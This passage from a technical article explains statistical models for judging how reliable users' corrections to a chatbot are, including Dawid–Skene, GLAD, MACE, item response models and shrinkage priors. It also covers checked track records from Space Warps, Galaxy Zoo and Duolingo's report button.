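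To choose between the two solutions, Gao and Zhou assume that the workers' average accuracy is above one half. Zhang and colleagues divide the labellers into three groups and assume that in each group the right answer is, on average, more common than any particular wrong one. These assumptions lead to the wrong solution if most users share the same false beliefs about most of the claims they judge. Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point about crowds with too many adversaries. An operator can instead use spot checks. If these show that the assistant is usually right, a solution in which most of its answers are wrong must be the reversed one.

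The likelihood can have several peaks, and because the EM algorithm never lowers the likelihood, a poor starting point can leave it stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Without the added counts, the worked example would have gone wrong immediately. User A matched the majority on all five claims, so A's estimated accuracy would have been exactly 1. Every later E-step would then have adopted A's answers, and every M-step would have kept A's accuracy at 1. Gao and Zhou avoid this by keeping every estimate slightly away from 0 and 1.

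Zhang and colleagues start the EM algorithm from a better estimate than the majority vote, using a method called spectral initialisation. They split the labellers at random into three groups, average the answers within each group, and tabulate how often the groups' answers occur together, two groups at a time and all three at once. An algebraic decomposition of these tables gives each group's average confusion matrix and the class frequencies. Comparing each labeller's answers with those of another group then gives that labeller's own matrix. The EM algorithm refines these estimates.

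Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of EM from this start labels every item correctly, with high probability, if there are enough labellers and items. They also prove that no other method could do this with many fewer labellers. The minimum depends on how much the average labeller's answers change with the truth. If readers correct 1 percent of wrong answers and 0.1 percent of right ones, any method needs about 37 readers per claim to avoid a substantial share of mistakes in the worst case.

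These guarantees show what is possible more than how the method will perform on a real dataset. The number of items that Zhang and colleagues require grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. Gao and Zhou prove that the share of wrong labels shrinks exponentially as workers are added, but their theorem assumes that every worker labels every item and that the number of items exceeds roughly the square of the number of workers. With 100 users, each would have to judge about 117,000 claims. In practice, a majority vote is usually a good enough starting point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on five real datasets, the two starting points led to error rates within about one percentage point of each other.

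### Too few shared claims

Two users' agreement can be measured only on claims that both judged. If they agree on 74 percent of 100 shared claims, that figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With five shared claims, the standard error is about 20 points. In the worked example, A and B agree on four of five claims, A and C on three, and B and C on two. Calculating A's accuracy from these rates with the one-coin formula requires taking the square root of a negative number.

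*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for sparse data that compares labellers two at a time, because comparing three at once takes more shared items. Its error falls with the square root of the number of items each pair shares. It also needs at least one reliable labeller, whom the operator doesn't have to identify. If one well-trained labeller shares items with everyone else, the method can estimate the others' reliability through that person. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning work so that every pair of labellers judges some of the same items. A chatbot operator can't do that, because users choose their own questions. In a collection as sparse as WildChat, most pairs of users will have no claim in common.

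Even a user with a long history may have judged few claims of the relevant kind. Zhang and colleagues' theorems imply that how precisely each row of a confusion matrix can be estimated depends on how many items of that class the labeller judged. If 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, a user who judges 100 answers has seen about five wrong ones. A hit rate of 0.3 estimated from those five has a standard error of about 0.2.

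The E-step treats the estimated accuracies as if they were known, so its probabilities are too extreme when the estimates rest on little data. In the worked example, one round gave claim 2 a probability of 0.95 based on three users with five judgments each. Pullin and colleagues instead draw many plausible sets of confusion matrices and average the results. They also start each labeller with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings per class, 60 percent of them correct. These changes make the probabilities better reflect the uncertainty in small samples, but they don't correct for users who make the same mistakes.

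### Shared errors look like reliability

Users who share a source get too much weight even when the operator knows their accuracies. When the operator has to estimate the accuracies from how often users agree, sharing a source also raises the estimates.

Suppose three users check answers with the same chatbot, which is right 70 percent of the time, and two others read the original documents and are right 90 percent of the time. The three chatbot users always agree. The model cannot represent a shared source, so it fits the data best by treating those three as always right. The other two each agree with them on 66 percent of claims, so the model estimates their accuracy at 66 percent. More data would only make the estimates settle more firmly on these values.

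Pepe and Janes show how much correlated errors can distort the model's estimates. In their example, 666 people took three hearing tests, and a separate, definitive measurement established who had impaired hearing. The tests' errors were clearly correlated. From the three tests alone, the model estimated that 54 percent had impaired hearing, when 42 percent did. It estimated the first test's hit rate at about 84 percent and its false-alarm rate at about 13 percent, when the true rates were 66 and 40 percent. For people with at least two positive tests, the model gave a probability of impairment of at least 0.78, but only about 55 percent of them were impaired.

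Pepe and Janes conclude that researchers should be cautious about latent class analysis in general. That may be too pessimistic for trained labellers who work separately. The hearing tests were weak, so shared errors accounted for much of their agreement. Users' corrections are probably more like the hearing tests, since each one is weak evidence and many users consult the same sources.

With a fourth labeller, some forms of dependence between labellers can be detected, but the data typically can't show which form is present. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones depend on each other. For an operator, that means finding out where users got their information before estimating how reliable they are.

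### When users only record objections

In the worked example, a 0 meant that the user had judged the answer and accepted it. Real corrections contain no zeros. If an operator gives the model only the objections, every recorded label is "wrong", and the best fit is that every disputed answer is wrong and every user is always right. This solution gives the data a probability of 1, so no other solution can fit better. Adding the assistant as another labeller, with its own answer to each claim, doesn't help, because it disagrees with every recorded user on every claim and would come out as the least reliable participant.

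The Dawid–Skene model allows labellers to skip items. Zhang and colleagues assume each worker has a fixed probability of labelling any item, whatever its true class. Skipped items then carry no information, so the model can ignore them. Users who correct a chatbot break this assumption, because they respond mostly when they think the answer is wrong.

The operator could instead enter a 0 for everyone who saw a claim and said nothing. The hit rate is then the chance that a user reads the claim, notices the error and reports it. This is acceptable because weighting needs only the combined rate. But the operator has to know who saw the claim, and many readers at once will stay silent about a claim buried in a long reply, which is another source of correlated labels. The hit rates are also very small. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, a user who corrects 1 percent of the wrong ones has to see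 about 2,000 answers to send one valid correction.

Asking a random sample of users whether a particular answer was right would avoid most of these problems. It would collect agreement as well as objections, and the operator could ask several people about the same claim. That would be a small labelling project, which is what the Dawid–Skene model was designed for.

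## Later models for sparse data, hard questions and specialised knowledge

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a user's error rates are the same for every claim, so someone who disputes only obscure tax rules will look worse than an equally able user who disputes only train times. It also estimates each user separately, which leaves almost no data for someone who has sent one correction. Many later variants relax one of these assumptions, but most do so by adding parameters, which are hard to estimate when most users send only one or two corrections.

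### Hard questions

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave every item a difficulty as well as giving every labeller an ability. In their model, GLAD, the log odds that user j is right about claim i are

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼeᵢ

Here aⱼ is the user's ability, which is negative for someone who is wrong more often than right, and eᵢ is the claim's easiness, which is always positive. As eᵢ approaches zero, every user's chance of being right approaches 50 percent. A user with ability 2 is right 95 percent of the time on a claim with easiness 1.5 and 62 percent of the time on one with easiness 0.25.

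The left side of the formula is the log-odds weight, so the total evidence on a claim is eᵢ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …). Difficulty scales this sum but never changes its sign. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, difficulty changes the confidence but not the answer. If the assistant is usually right, difficulty can also change the answer, because corrections that overturn an easy claim may not overturn a hard one.

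Difficulty also affects the estimates of ability. In a talk from the same year, *Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets*, the GLAD researchers explain that the algorithm raises a labeller's estimated ability when they have been right more often than the current estimates predict, and gives easy items more weight. For a labeller with ability 1, a mistake on an item with easiness 3 pushes the estimate down about nine times as strongly as one on an item with easiness 0.5.

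A simulation in the GLAD paper shows what goes wrong when a model ignores differences in difficulty. Half the images were so easy that everyone labelled them correctly. On the other half, good labellers were right 95 percent of the time and bad ones 54 percent. The Dawid–Skene model averages over both halves, so it estimates accuracy at 97.5 percent for good labellers and 77 percent for bad ones, and gives a good labeller about three times the weight of a bad one. On the hard images, the only ones where weighting matters, the ratio should be about 18. GLAD made roughly half as many errors as Dawid–Skene. The paper reports 25 good labellers for each bad one, but with that mix a majority vote would almost never fail, and it failed on 11 percent of images, so the ratio was probably reversed.

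GLAD resembles item response theory, which test designers use to grade pupils and exam questions together. Item response models normally subtract difficulty instead of multiplying by easiness. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted three standard versions to labels without telling the models the right answers:

- one parameter per item: log odds = aⱼ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is the difficulty
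- two parameters: log odds = sᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ), where sᵢ, the discrimination, is how sharply the item separates able from less able people
- three parameters: the same, plus a floor cᵢ, the chance that someone with no ability is right by luck

In GLAD, anyone with positive ability is more likely to be right than wrong on every claim. If a model instead subtracts a claim's difficulty from the user's ability, users whose ability is below the difficulty will probably get the claim wrong. Such a model can therefore represent a claim that misleads most people, such as one about a rule that changed last month, and can favour the answer of a few able users over that of the majority.

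Both kinds of model need several people to judge the same claim before they can tell whether it is hard, and most disputed claims have only one correction, so an operator would do better to estimate difficulty for a whole topic. GLAD also cannot represent users who object too readily. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) found in simulations that GLAD did worse than a majority vote when labellers differed greatly in this tendency. Users who send corrections probably differ in it more than paid labellers do.

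### Careless answers

Some people are wrong because they aren't trying. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were dealing with paid workers who clicked through tasks as fast as possible, often choosing the first option every time. Their model, MACE, supposes that on each item a worker either gives the true answer or ignores the item and picks from a fixed personal habit:

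θⱼ(l | k) = tⱼ[l = k] + (1 − tⱼ)gⱼ(l)

The number tⱼ is how often worker j tries, and gⱼ(l) is how often they pick label l when they don't. With seven weekdays to choose from, the model needs seven numbers per user, while a full confusion matrix needs 42. Hovy and colleagues kept the model small because a model with many parameters and no answer key tends to fit coincidences.

For a plain right-or-wrong dispute, both models have two numbers per user, and tⱼ is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. MACE is then the Dawid–Skene model, except that it doesn't allow for users who object more often to right answers than to wrong ones. Attention alone doesn't determine the weight. Suppose two users each pay attention to 20 percent of answers. When not paying attention, one objects to 2 percent of answers and the other to 90 percent. The first has a hit rate of 0.216 and a false-alarm rate of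 0.016, so a correction from that user multiplies the odds of an error by 13.5. The second has rates of 0.92 and 0.72, so a correction multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

MACE assumes that people who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A user who reads American dates as day first makes honest, consistent mistakes, and MACE can only treat them as carelessness. The model is better suited to finding people who type "wrong" after every response. Hovy and colleagues also warn against the alternative of removing whoever agrees least with everyone else, because agreement always rises after a removal, until only one person is left.

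### Using the content of the claim

The models so far ignore what the claim is about. Before any corrections arrive, they consider every answer equally likely to be wrong. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, replaced that shared starting point with a classifier's prediction. Their problem was training software to spot cancer in scans that several radiologists had labelled differently. For corrections, the formula is

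log odds that claim i is wrong = w·xᵢ + c + Σⱼ yᵢⱼ[log(hⱼ/(1 − hⱼ)) + log((1 − fⱼ)/fⱼ)]

The features xᵢ describe the claim, including its topic and whether it contains a date, and the classifier learns their weights w. The term yᵢⱼ is 1 if user j corrected the claim, hⱼ and fⱼ are that user's hit and false-alarm rates, and c is what the users would contribute if none of them corrected the claim. The bracket is the difference between what a user's correction adds and what their silence adds.

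The EM algorithm runs as before, except that the M-step also trains the classifier on the current probabilities. The classifier and the estimates of the reliabilities and answers then improve together. In tests on 2,115 mammogram regions with simulated radiologists, this gave a better classifier than estimating the labels first and then training on them.

The probability that a single correction is right depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong about that kind of question. The careful user has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. If a classifier finds that the assistant gets 20 percent of current deadlines wrong, this user's correction of a deadline is right with probability 0.88. If the assistant gets 1 percent of capital cities wrong, the same user's correction of a capital is right with probability 0.23.

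Content also helps when the table is nearly empty, because a classifier can link users who judged similar claims even if they never judged the same one. If many people report that the assistant gives outdated visa fees, a single correction to another visa fee becomes more credible, and so does the user who sent it.

The classifier learns from the users it is supposed to help judge, so if most of them share a false belief, it will pick up that belief and then appear to confirm it. A classifier built on the assistant's own internal representations may miss the same errors as the assistant and underrate the users who catch them. Spot checks on the classifier are therefore more valuable than spot checks on any one user.

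### Specialised knowledge and readiness to object

Raykar and colleagues note that constant error rates aren't quite realistic, because some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion. Welinder and colleagues let ability vary. They place each item at a point vᵢ in a space of a few dimensions and give each labeller a direction uⱼ and a threshold τⱼ:

probability that user j objects to claim i = Φ(uⱼ·vᵢ − τⱼ)

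Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The direction of the vector uⱼ represents what the person attends to, its length represents how precisely they judge, and τⱼ is how strong a signal they need before they object. The model infers all three from the labels alone. In one test, 40 people looked at each photograph of a waterbird and said whether it showed a duck. The fitted directions separated people into roughly three groups: those who could pick out ducks, those who also accepted grebes, and those who accepted grebes and geese.

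With corrections, one dimension might be knowledge of visas and another knowledge of tax. A user who knows a lot about visas and nothing about tax would get a large weight on visa claims and almost none on tax claims. An operator probably shouldn't try to discover the dimensions this way, because the waterbird test had 40 answers per photograph. But an operator already knows what each claim is about, so *Modeling annotator expertise* (2010), whose model makes accuracy depend on the observed input, is closer to what an operator could use. In its experiments, expertise varied across real tasks.

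The threshold is useful even with a single dimension. Signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise, measures a person's ability to tell right from wrong answers as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

The careful user has a d′ of 1.8. Someone with the same d′ who objects more readily might catch 60 percent of errors instead of 30, but have a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent instead of 1. When 5 percent of answers are wrong, the careful user's correction is right with probability 0.61 and the eager user's with probability 0.34. Each of the eager user's corrections therefore deserves less weight, even though this person knows just as much and finds twice as many errors. A single score for user quality would not show this difference.

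### Shared errors

When several users have read the same outdated page, they object together. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, handle such dependence with a model called EBCC. It divides each true class into hidden subtypes and assumes that labellers err independently only within a subtype:

P(all answers on claim i | k) = Σₘ ρₖₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k, m)

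The number ρₖₘ is the share of class k that belongs to subtype m. For corrections, the class of right answers might have two subtypes, ordinary answers and answers about something that changed recently.

Suppose 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong and 2 percent of its right answers concern a recent change. People relying on old pages object to those right answers as often as users object to wrong ones. Corrections can then rule out the ordinary right answers, but they can't distinguish wrong answers from right answers about recent changes. However many corrections arrive, the probability that the answer is wrong never exceeds about 0.72. If users' errors were independent, it would approach 1.

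This describes the deadline case better than the Dawid–Skene model does. But the model can find a subtype only if it recurs across many claims with the same users reacting to it, so a single outdated notice isn't enough. In *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues model a more visible form of dependence, in which workers can see earlier labels. An operator who shows users that others have disputed an answer creates this kind of dependence and should record who saw the dispute notice.

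### Users with one or two corrections

None of these additions helps much with a user who has made only one correction. Shrinkage does help, because it pulls an estimate based on few observations towards the population average.

Suppose staff have checked a large sample of corrections and 15 percent of them proved right. The operator expresses this as a Beta(3, 17) prior, a distribution over possible success rates with mean 3/20. In effect, every user starts with 20 imaginary corrections, 3 of them right. After n checked corrections, s of them right, the estimate is

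(3 + s)/(20 + n)

A user with 3 right out of 3 gets an estimate of 6/23, or 0.26, and a user with 30 right out of 40 gets 33/60, or 0.55. Shrinkage therefore ranks the second user higher, although the first has the higher raw share, 100 percent against 75 percent. The estimate is a weighted average of the user's own share and 0.15, and the user's own share has weight n/(n + 20), where n is the user's number of corrections. That weight is 13 percent for the first user and 67 percent for the second. A new user would need 18 right corrections in a row to reach 0.55.

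The formula also works when nobody has checked the corrections. Raykar and colleagues put Beta priors on each person's hit rate and on the rate at which they accept right answers, and add the imaginary counts to the fractional counts from the E-step. They use the most probable value instead of the average, which makes little difference once the counts are large. Shrinkage can't repair bad probabilities from the E-step. If the E-step treats a group's shared errors as correct, the fractional counts will make its members look highly reliable.

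The figure of 20 imaginary corrections matters as much as the average of 15 percent. Beta(3, 17) has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it implies that almost no user is right more than half the time. A user with 30 out of 40 should make the operator doubt that. The population could instead contain two sorts of people. If 10 percent of users are right 60 percent of the time and the other 90 percent are right 10 percent of the time, the average is still 15 percent, but the estimates are very different:

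| Checked corrections | Raw share right | Estimate with Beta(3, 17) | Estimate with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With two groups of users, three right corrections are nearly enough to show that a user belongs to the better one. A hierarchical prior estimates the spread of users' abilities from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Wullschleger and colleagues, for example, assume that abilities follow a normal distribution and estimate its mean and width along with the model's other parameters.

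The operator can make a first estimate of how much reliability varies between users from those who have two checked corrections each. If all users were equally reliable, both corrections would be right for 2.3 percent of these users. With Beta(3, 17) the figure is 2.9 percent, and with the two groups it is 4.5 percent. Data from users with a single checked correction show only the average reliability. Distinguishing two groups from a wide but smooth spread takes more checked corrections per user.

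Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, build the grouping into the model. They observe that most crowd workers contribute very few labels while a few contribute a great many. Their model learns a small number of worker types, each with its own confusion matrix, and assumes that each worker's matrix varies slightly from their type's. A worker's estimate stays close to that of the type they most resemble if they have given only three labels, but depends mostly on their own labels if they have given thousands. The model also determines the number of types. For an operator, the types might be users who quote documents, users who object to everything, and users who are mostly right but rarely submit corrections.

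### What a newcomer's weight should be

A newcomer's estimate is the population average, 0.15 in this example. To turn it into a weight, the operator has to divide out the assistant's error rate. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, the odds of an error are 1 to 19 before the correction and 15 to 85 after it, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 3.4.

The same calculation gives 6.7 for the user with 3 out of 3 and 23 for the user with 30 out of 40. The log-odds weights are 1.2 for a newcomer, 1.9 for the user with 3 out of 3 and 3.1 for the user with 30 out of 40, so this last user counts as much as about two and a half newcomers. One correction from that user makes an error 55 percent likely, while corrections from three independent newcomers make it about 66 percent likely.

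Newcomers' corrections are usually worth counting from the start, since nearly all the people in a collection like WildChat are newcomers and their combined evidence is considerable. The share of users' *first* corrections that proved right is a better starting estimate of a newcomer's reliability than the 15 percent average for all corrections. Frequent correctors supply a disproportionate share of all corrections, so if they are unusually good or bad, the average describes them better than it describes someone writing in for the first time. If possible, the share for first corrections should be calculated separately for each topic and for corrections with and without a source.

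### The cost of extra parameters

Each model has to estimate its additional numbers from the same few corrections. For claims that are simply right or wrong, the counts are:

| Model | Numbers per user | Numbers per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One-coin | 1 | 0 |
| Dawid–Skene or MACE | 2 | 0 |
| GLAD or one-parameter item response | 1 | 1 |
| Two-parameter item response | 1 | 2 |
| Three-parameter item response | 1 | 3 |
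| Welinder and colleagues, two dimensions | 3 | 2 |
| EBCC, three subtypes per class | 6 | 0 |

Wullschleger and colleagues tested how well item response models can be fitted without the true answers. They fitted each model to six datasets, once with the answers and once without. The ability estimates were almost the same on five of the six datasets. Difficulty estimates matched less well, discrimination estimates less well still, and the guessing floor was the hardest to recover. Even the sparsest dataset averaged 34 labels per person, which is more than user corrections usually provide. An operator can therefore have some confidence in such a model's ability estimates, but much less in what the model implies about a particular claim.

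Some model parameters can't be determined from the data alone, however much there is. In GLAD, doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the prior sets the scale. Wullschleger and colleagues extend their models with an adjustment for how well each person recognises each class. They find that only the sum of ability and adjustment affects the fit, so the two can't be separated without a further constraint.

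They also describe a mirror-image problem like the one in the Dawid–Skene model. Reversing every true label, ability and difficulty gives an equally good fit. To avoid the reversed solution, they start from the majority vote and check the result afterwards. They argue that a flip is likely only when more than half the labels are wrong, in which case the data would be uninformative anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to corrections, which still carry information when only 15 percent of them are right. In that case, a model that starts from the majority of recorded objections would start near the reversed solution. The operator should start from the assistant's answers and hold the labels of staff-checked claims fixed. Whitehill and colleagues fix known answers by setting their prior probability very high.

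The starting assumption about how many answers are wrong also needs care. Wullschleger and colleagues found that the choice of prior for the true labels strongly affected how trustworthy the output probabilities were, and that the best choice differed between datasets. They avoided the problem by treating all classes as equally likely, but an operator whose assistant is right 95 percent of the time can't do that.

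Richer models can be less accurate than simpler ones when data are sparse. *Understanding the Essence* (Chen, Feng and Zhang, 2025) describes a dataset with 1,000 labels from 38 people on 100 items in five classes, where the plain Dawid–Skene model was more accurate than four of its successors, including EBCC and the community model. One dataset of 100 items is weak evidence, and Chen and colleagues picked it to motivate their own method. But the arithmetic supports them, because even the Dawid–Skene model has 764 parameters to estimate from those 1,000 labels.

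Chen and colleagues cut the number by having everyone share a few prototype confusion matrices and estimating only how much each person resembles each prototype. With two prototypes, the same dataset needs 82 numbers. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) also keeps the number small, by giving each worker one reliability number drawn from a shared distribution. Chen and colleagues rate this the best of the single-number models, though less robust than models with confusion matrices. An operator can't use a single number to tell a careful user from an eager one, so corrections probably need at least two rates per user, shrunk towards a few shared types. Difficulty and subject are best handled through the content of the claim, where the operator can estimate them from everyone's corrections at once.

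## Track records built from checked corrections

An operator can also estimate a user's reliability by checking whether their past corrections were right. A correction counts as checked once a reviewer, a tool or a later event has confirmed or rejected it. Each check takes effort, but checking avoids the main weakness of estimating reliability from agreement, which is that people who share a mistake look reliable. If three users repeat the same wrong answer from a chatbot, a staff member who opens the original document will mark all three wrong.

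### From a check to a weight

Suppose staff check the fee in the toy table and find that it is £45, as User B said. User B now has one right correction out of one. Adding it to the same 20 imaginary corrections as before, 3 of them right, raises B's estimate from 0.15 to 4/21, or 0.19. B's next correction then multiplies the odds of an error by about 4.5, compared with 3.4 for a newcomer.

Calculating that factor requires the assistant's error rate at the time of the correction, so the operator should store that rate with each verdict. Checking corrections doesn't show how strongly B's silence suggests that an answer is correct. To estimate that, the operator would need to know which wrong answers B read and left uncorrected.

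One check can score several users. Suppose an answer gave a deadline as Friday and a check shows it was Monday. The four users who said Monday were right, and so was the one who typed only "that's wrong". The user who said Thursday was right that Friday was wrong but gave a wrong replacement. For each correction, the operator should therefore record separately whether the answer was wrong and whether any replacement was right. Reviewers should judge a correction by the facts on the day the user sent it, so a user who said Monday was right even if the office has since moved the deadline to Wednesday.

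An operator's aims of fixing the most important answers and learning about users can conflict. Staff should check claims that many people ask about to serve the first aim. To serve the second, they should check corrections from people who write often and have few verdicts so far, even if the disputed claim is trivial. Some verdicts take almost no effort, such as whether a program runs or who won a disputed election once the result is public.

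### Hidden test questions

A project that assigns work can mix in items with known answers. Space Warps, an astronomy project run by volunteers and researchers, has done this for over a decade. Volunteers look for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or several images. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes the first search, in which about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images over eight months.

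The test images were real images, some with a simulated lens added and others in which experts had found no lens. Tests made up 40 percent of a volunteer's first 20 images, about 30 percent of the next 20 and 20 percent of the 20 after that, then levelled off at 10 percent. This share depended on how many images a volunteer had classified, not on how well they had done. Volunteers knew that some images were tests, but they learned which ones only after answering, when a message told them whether they were right.

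The software keeps a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each volunteer. Space Warps now also searches images from the Euclid space telescope, and Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, give the current formula. For each kind of test image, the rate is

(1 + times the volunteer answered "lens")/(2 + test images of that kind seen)

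A volunteer who marks a lens in 8 of 9 images that contain one, and in 1 of 9 that don't, has an estimated hit rate of 9/11 and a false-alarm rate of 2/11. A report of a lens from this volunteer multiplies the odds that the image contains one by 4.5, and a report of no lens divides them by 4.5. The 2015 search started each image at a 1 in 5,000 probability of containing a lens and accepted it as a candidate at 0.95, so eight such volunteers in a row would have had to report a lens.

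A new volunteer starts with both rates at 0.5, so their answers change nothing. This works for Space Warps because volunteers usually get a test within their first few images, but it doesn't work for a chatbot operator, who may never check most newcomers.

To measure what the weights added, Marshall and colleagues also ran the analysis with the same fixed rates for every volunteer. That version never reached 80 percent of the simulated lenses in the first stage of the search, or 60 percent in the harder second stage. With learned rates, the system found about 90 percent in both stages with very few false alarms. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the researchers left out simulated lenses that were hard to see and tested the system on the same images they had used to score the volunteers. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of 10 to 30 points.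 *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (2017) reports a similar benefit in a search for objects that appear or brighten suddenly, such as exploding stars, where the Space Warps method considerably improved on a basic score from the same volunteers.

Volunteers still missed some real lenses even though their votes were weighted. *Space Warps II* (2015) found that most of the votes on those lenses came from people with low scores. Using only the votes of high scorers would have recovered 40 percent of them. The software withdrew an image once enough volunteers had rejected it, so it probably withdrew some images before a skilled volunteer saw them. An operator could avoid this by asking users with good records about a disputed claim before closing it.

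Test questions can also be combined with the EM algorithm. For the second stage, Marshall and colleagues estimated the volunteers' rates and the image probabilities together, instead of updating them one vote at a time. They detected over 85 percent of the simulated lenses with no false alarms. This was slightly better than the step-by-step version, but the difference could be chance because there were only 152 simulated lenses.

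### Scoring old answers afterwards

A chatbot operator can't plant wrong answers in people's conversations to see who notices, because the people who didn't notice would act on them. Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies, shows another way. Its second phase had no hidden tests, so Beck, Scarlata and colleagues (2018) created some afterward in *Integrating human and machine intelligence in galaxy morphology classification tasks*. They took 3,496 galaxies that volunteers had already judged, had at least five astronomers label each one, and scored the volunteers' answers against the astronomers' majority. They then reprocessed three months of votes on whether a galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disk.

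Beck and colleagues classified 226,124 galaxies by weighting votes and stopping the voting on each galaxy once its probability was high or low enough. The original project, which needed at least 30 votes per galaxy, classified about 48,000 in the same time. The two sets of labels matched 95.7 percent of the time. The original labels were unweighted majority votes and could themselves be wrong, and most of the mismatches were galaxies on which the original volunteers had split almost evenly.

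Part of this gain comes from stopping early on easy galaxies. To isolate the effect of weighting, Beck and colleagues kept the same stopping rule but simulated volunteers who all had the same average error rates. The simulated volunteers needed a median of 30 votes per galaxy, while the real volunteers, weighted individually, needed 9. The threefold saving is approximate because one side of the comparison is simulated. It is still a good result for such short track records, since half the volunteers had judged only one or two of the astronomers' galaxies.

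The weights sometimes caused errors, because two volunteers with nearly perfect records could decide a galaxy's classification by themselves, and occasionally both were wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of votes as well as a high probability. The operator could similarly require at least two independent sources for a correction before the assistant changes an answer for everyone, however good one user's record is.

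An operator can copy the Galaxy Zoo approach by having staff check a few hundred claims that many people have asked about, then searching old conversations for everyone who received answers about them. Users gain credit for correcting wrong answers and lose it for disputing right ones. This also provides evidence about users who stayed silent, which checking corrections as they arrive does not, although the operator still can't tell from the logs who read the answer.

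### Duolingo's report button

The closest documented precedent for scoring users' corrections comes from Duolingo. Its learners translate sentences, and the app compares each answer with a list of accepted translations. These lists are incomplete because a sentence can have a huge number of acceptable translations. One sentence in the English course for Chinese speakers had over six billion, according to Duolingo's *Using AI to open up bottlenecks in course content creation*. When the app rejects an answer, the learner can press a report button and choose "My answer should have been accepted". This is a full correction because the learner disputes the app's verdict and supplies a replacement.

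At first, reviewers saw the reports sorted by how many learners had sent the same answer. In a blog post from around the end of 2019, Duolingo measured this ranking by its area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right report ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The ranking scored about 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

That is a weak result for equal counting. If the scores of right and wrong reports follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 means that about 16 percent of the reports in the top tenth of the list would be correct, compared with about 10 percent of all reports at the time. One likely reason is that learners make the same mistakes, so a popular wrong translation collects many reports, just as several people who read last year's notice would all vote for Monday.

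In early 2019, Duolingo switched to ranking learners' reports with logistic regression, which scores each feature of a report and adds up the scores. The features were mostly single words and pairs of words in the learner's answer, along with the changes needed to turn it into an accepted translation. For example, a report containing "a apple" is probably a mistake. Duolingo trained the model on its reviewers' past decisions to accept or reject reports, and the new ranking beat the old one on every course. It worked even on small courses, because decisions about English sentences from a French course helped to rank reports about English sentences from the Klingon course.

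This version judged what the learner wrote and ignored who wrote it. A later post, which Duolingo published without a year on its figures, describes a "Report Quality Estimation Tool" that also considers the user who sent the report, the number of people who reported the same answer, and how far the answer is from known translations. The published figures fit together as follows:

| Period | Volume | Share judged correct | How Duolingo ranked reports |
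|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2019 | – | – | Number of identical reports |
| Around the end of 2019 | – | About 10% of reports | Wording of the answer |
| 2020 | 0.5 to 1 million a week | About 10% | Wording of the answer |
| Later, year not given (8 February to 8 March) | About 200,000 a day, 72% of them "My answer should have been accepted" | About 15% of the "should have been accepted" reports reviewed | Answer, number of reports and reporting user |

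The 2020 figures come from Burr Settles, then Duolingo's research director, in VentureBeat's *How Duolingo uses AI in every part of its app*. The 15 percent refers to reports that staff reviewed, and if staff start at the top of a good ranking, those reports will be better than the rest. The rise from 10 to 15 percent therefore doesn't show that learners became more accurate.

Duolingo has not said how much accuracy it gained by taking into account who filed each report, the most relevant number here. Its other evidence concerns the ranking tool as a whole. Settles said that new courses used to take about six months to leave beta testing, while Latin and Scottish Gaelic, which he thought were the first courses launched after the tool, took five weeks. Two courses are too few to show how much of that difference was due to the tool. Duolingo also used the score cautiously, ranking reports without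 discarding the low-scoring ones, although staff could never get through the whole list.

Duolingo doesn't appear to have described a successor. A system that could list every acceptable translation would make most reports unnecessary, and in 2020 the company invited outside researchers to build one. The best systems scored about 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that combined correctness and completeness. According to *Machine Translation in Action*, the company has since used generative AI to produce 148 new courses. In July 2026, learners were still complaining that new flashcards rejected reasonable answers (Android Authority, *Duolingo's big course upgrade is making some learners feel lost*, 2026).

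### Checks by tools and models

Staff can check only a small share of corrections, so an operator will want software to check the rest. A search tool could open this year's official notice and compare the date. This works well for claims with one authoritative source, but if the tool instead finds the outdated page that misled the users, it will mark their mistake as correct and raise their scores.

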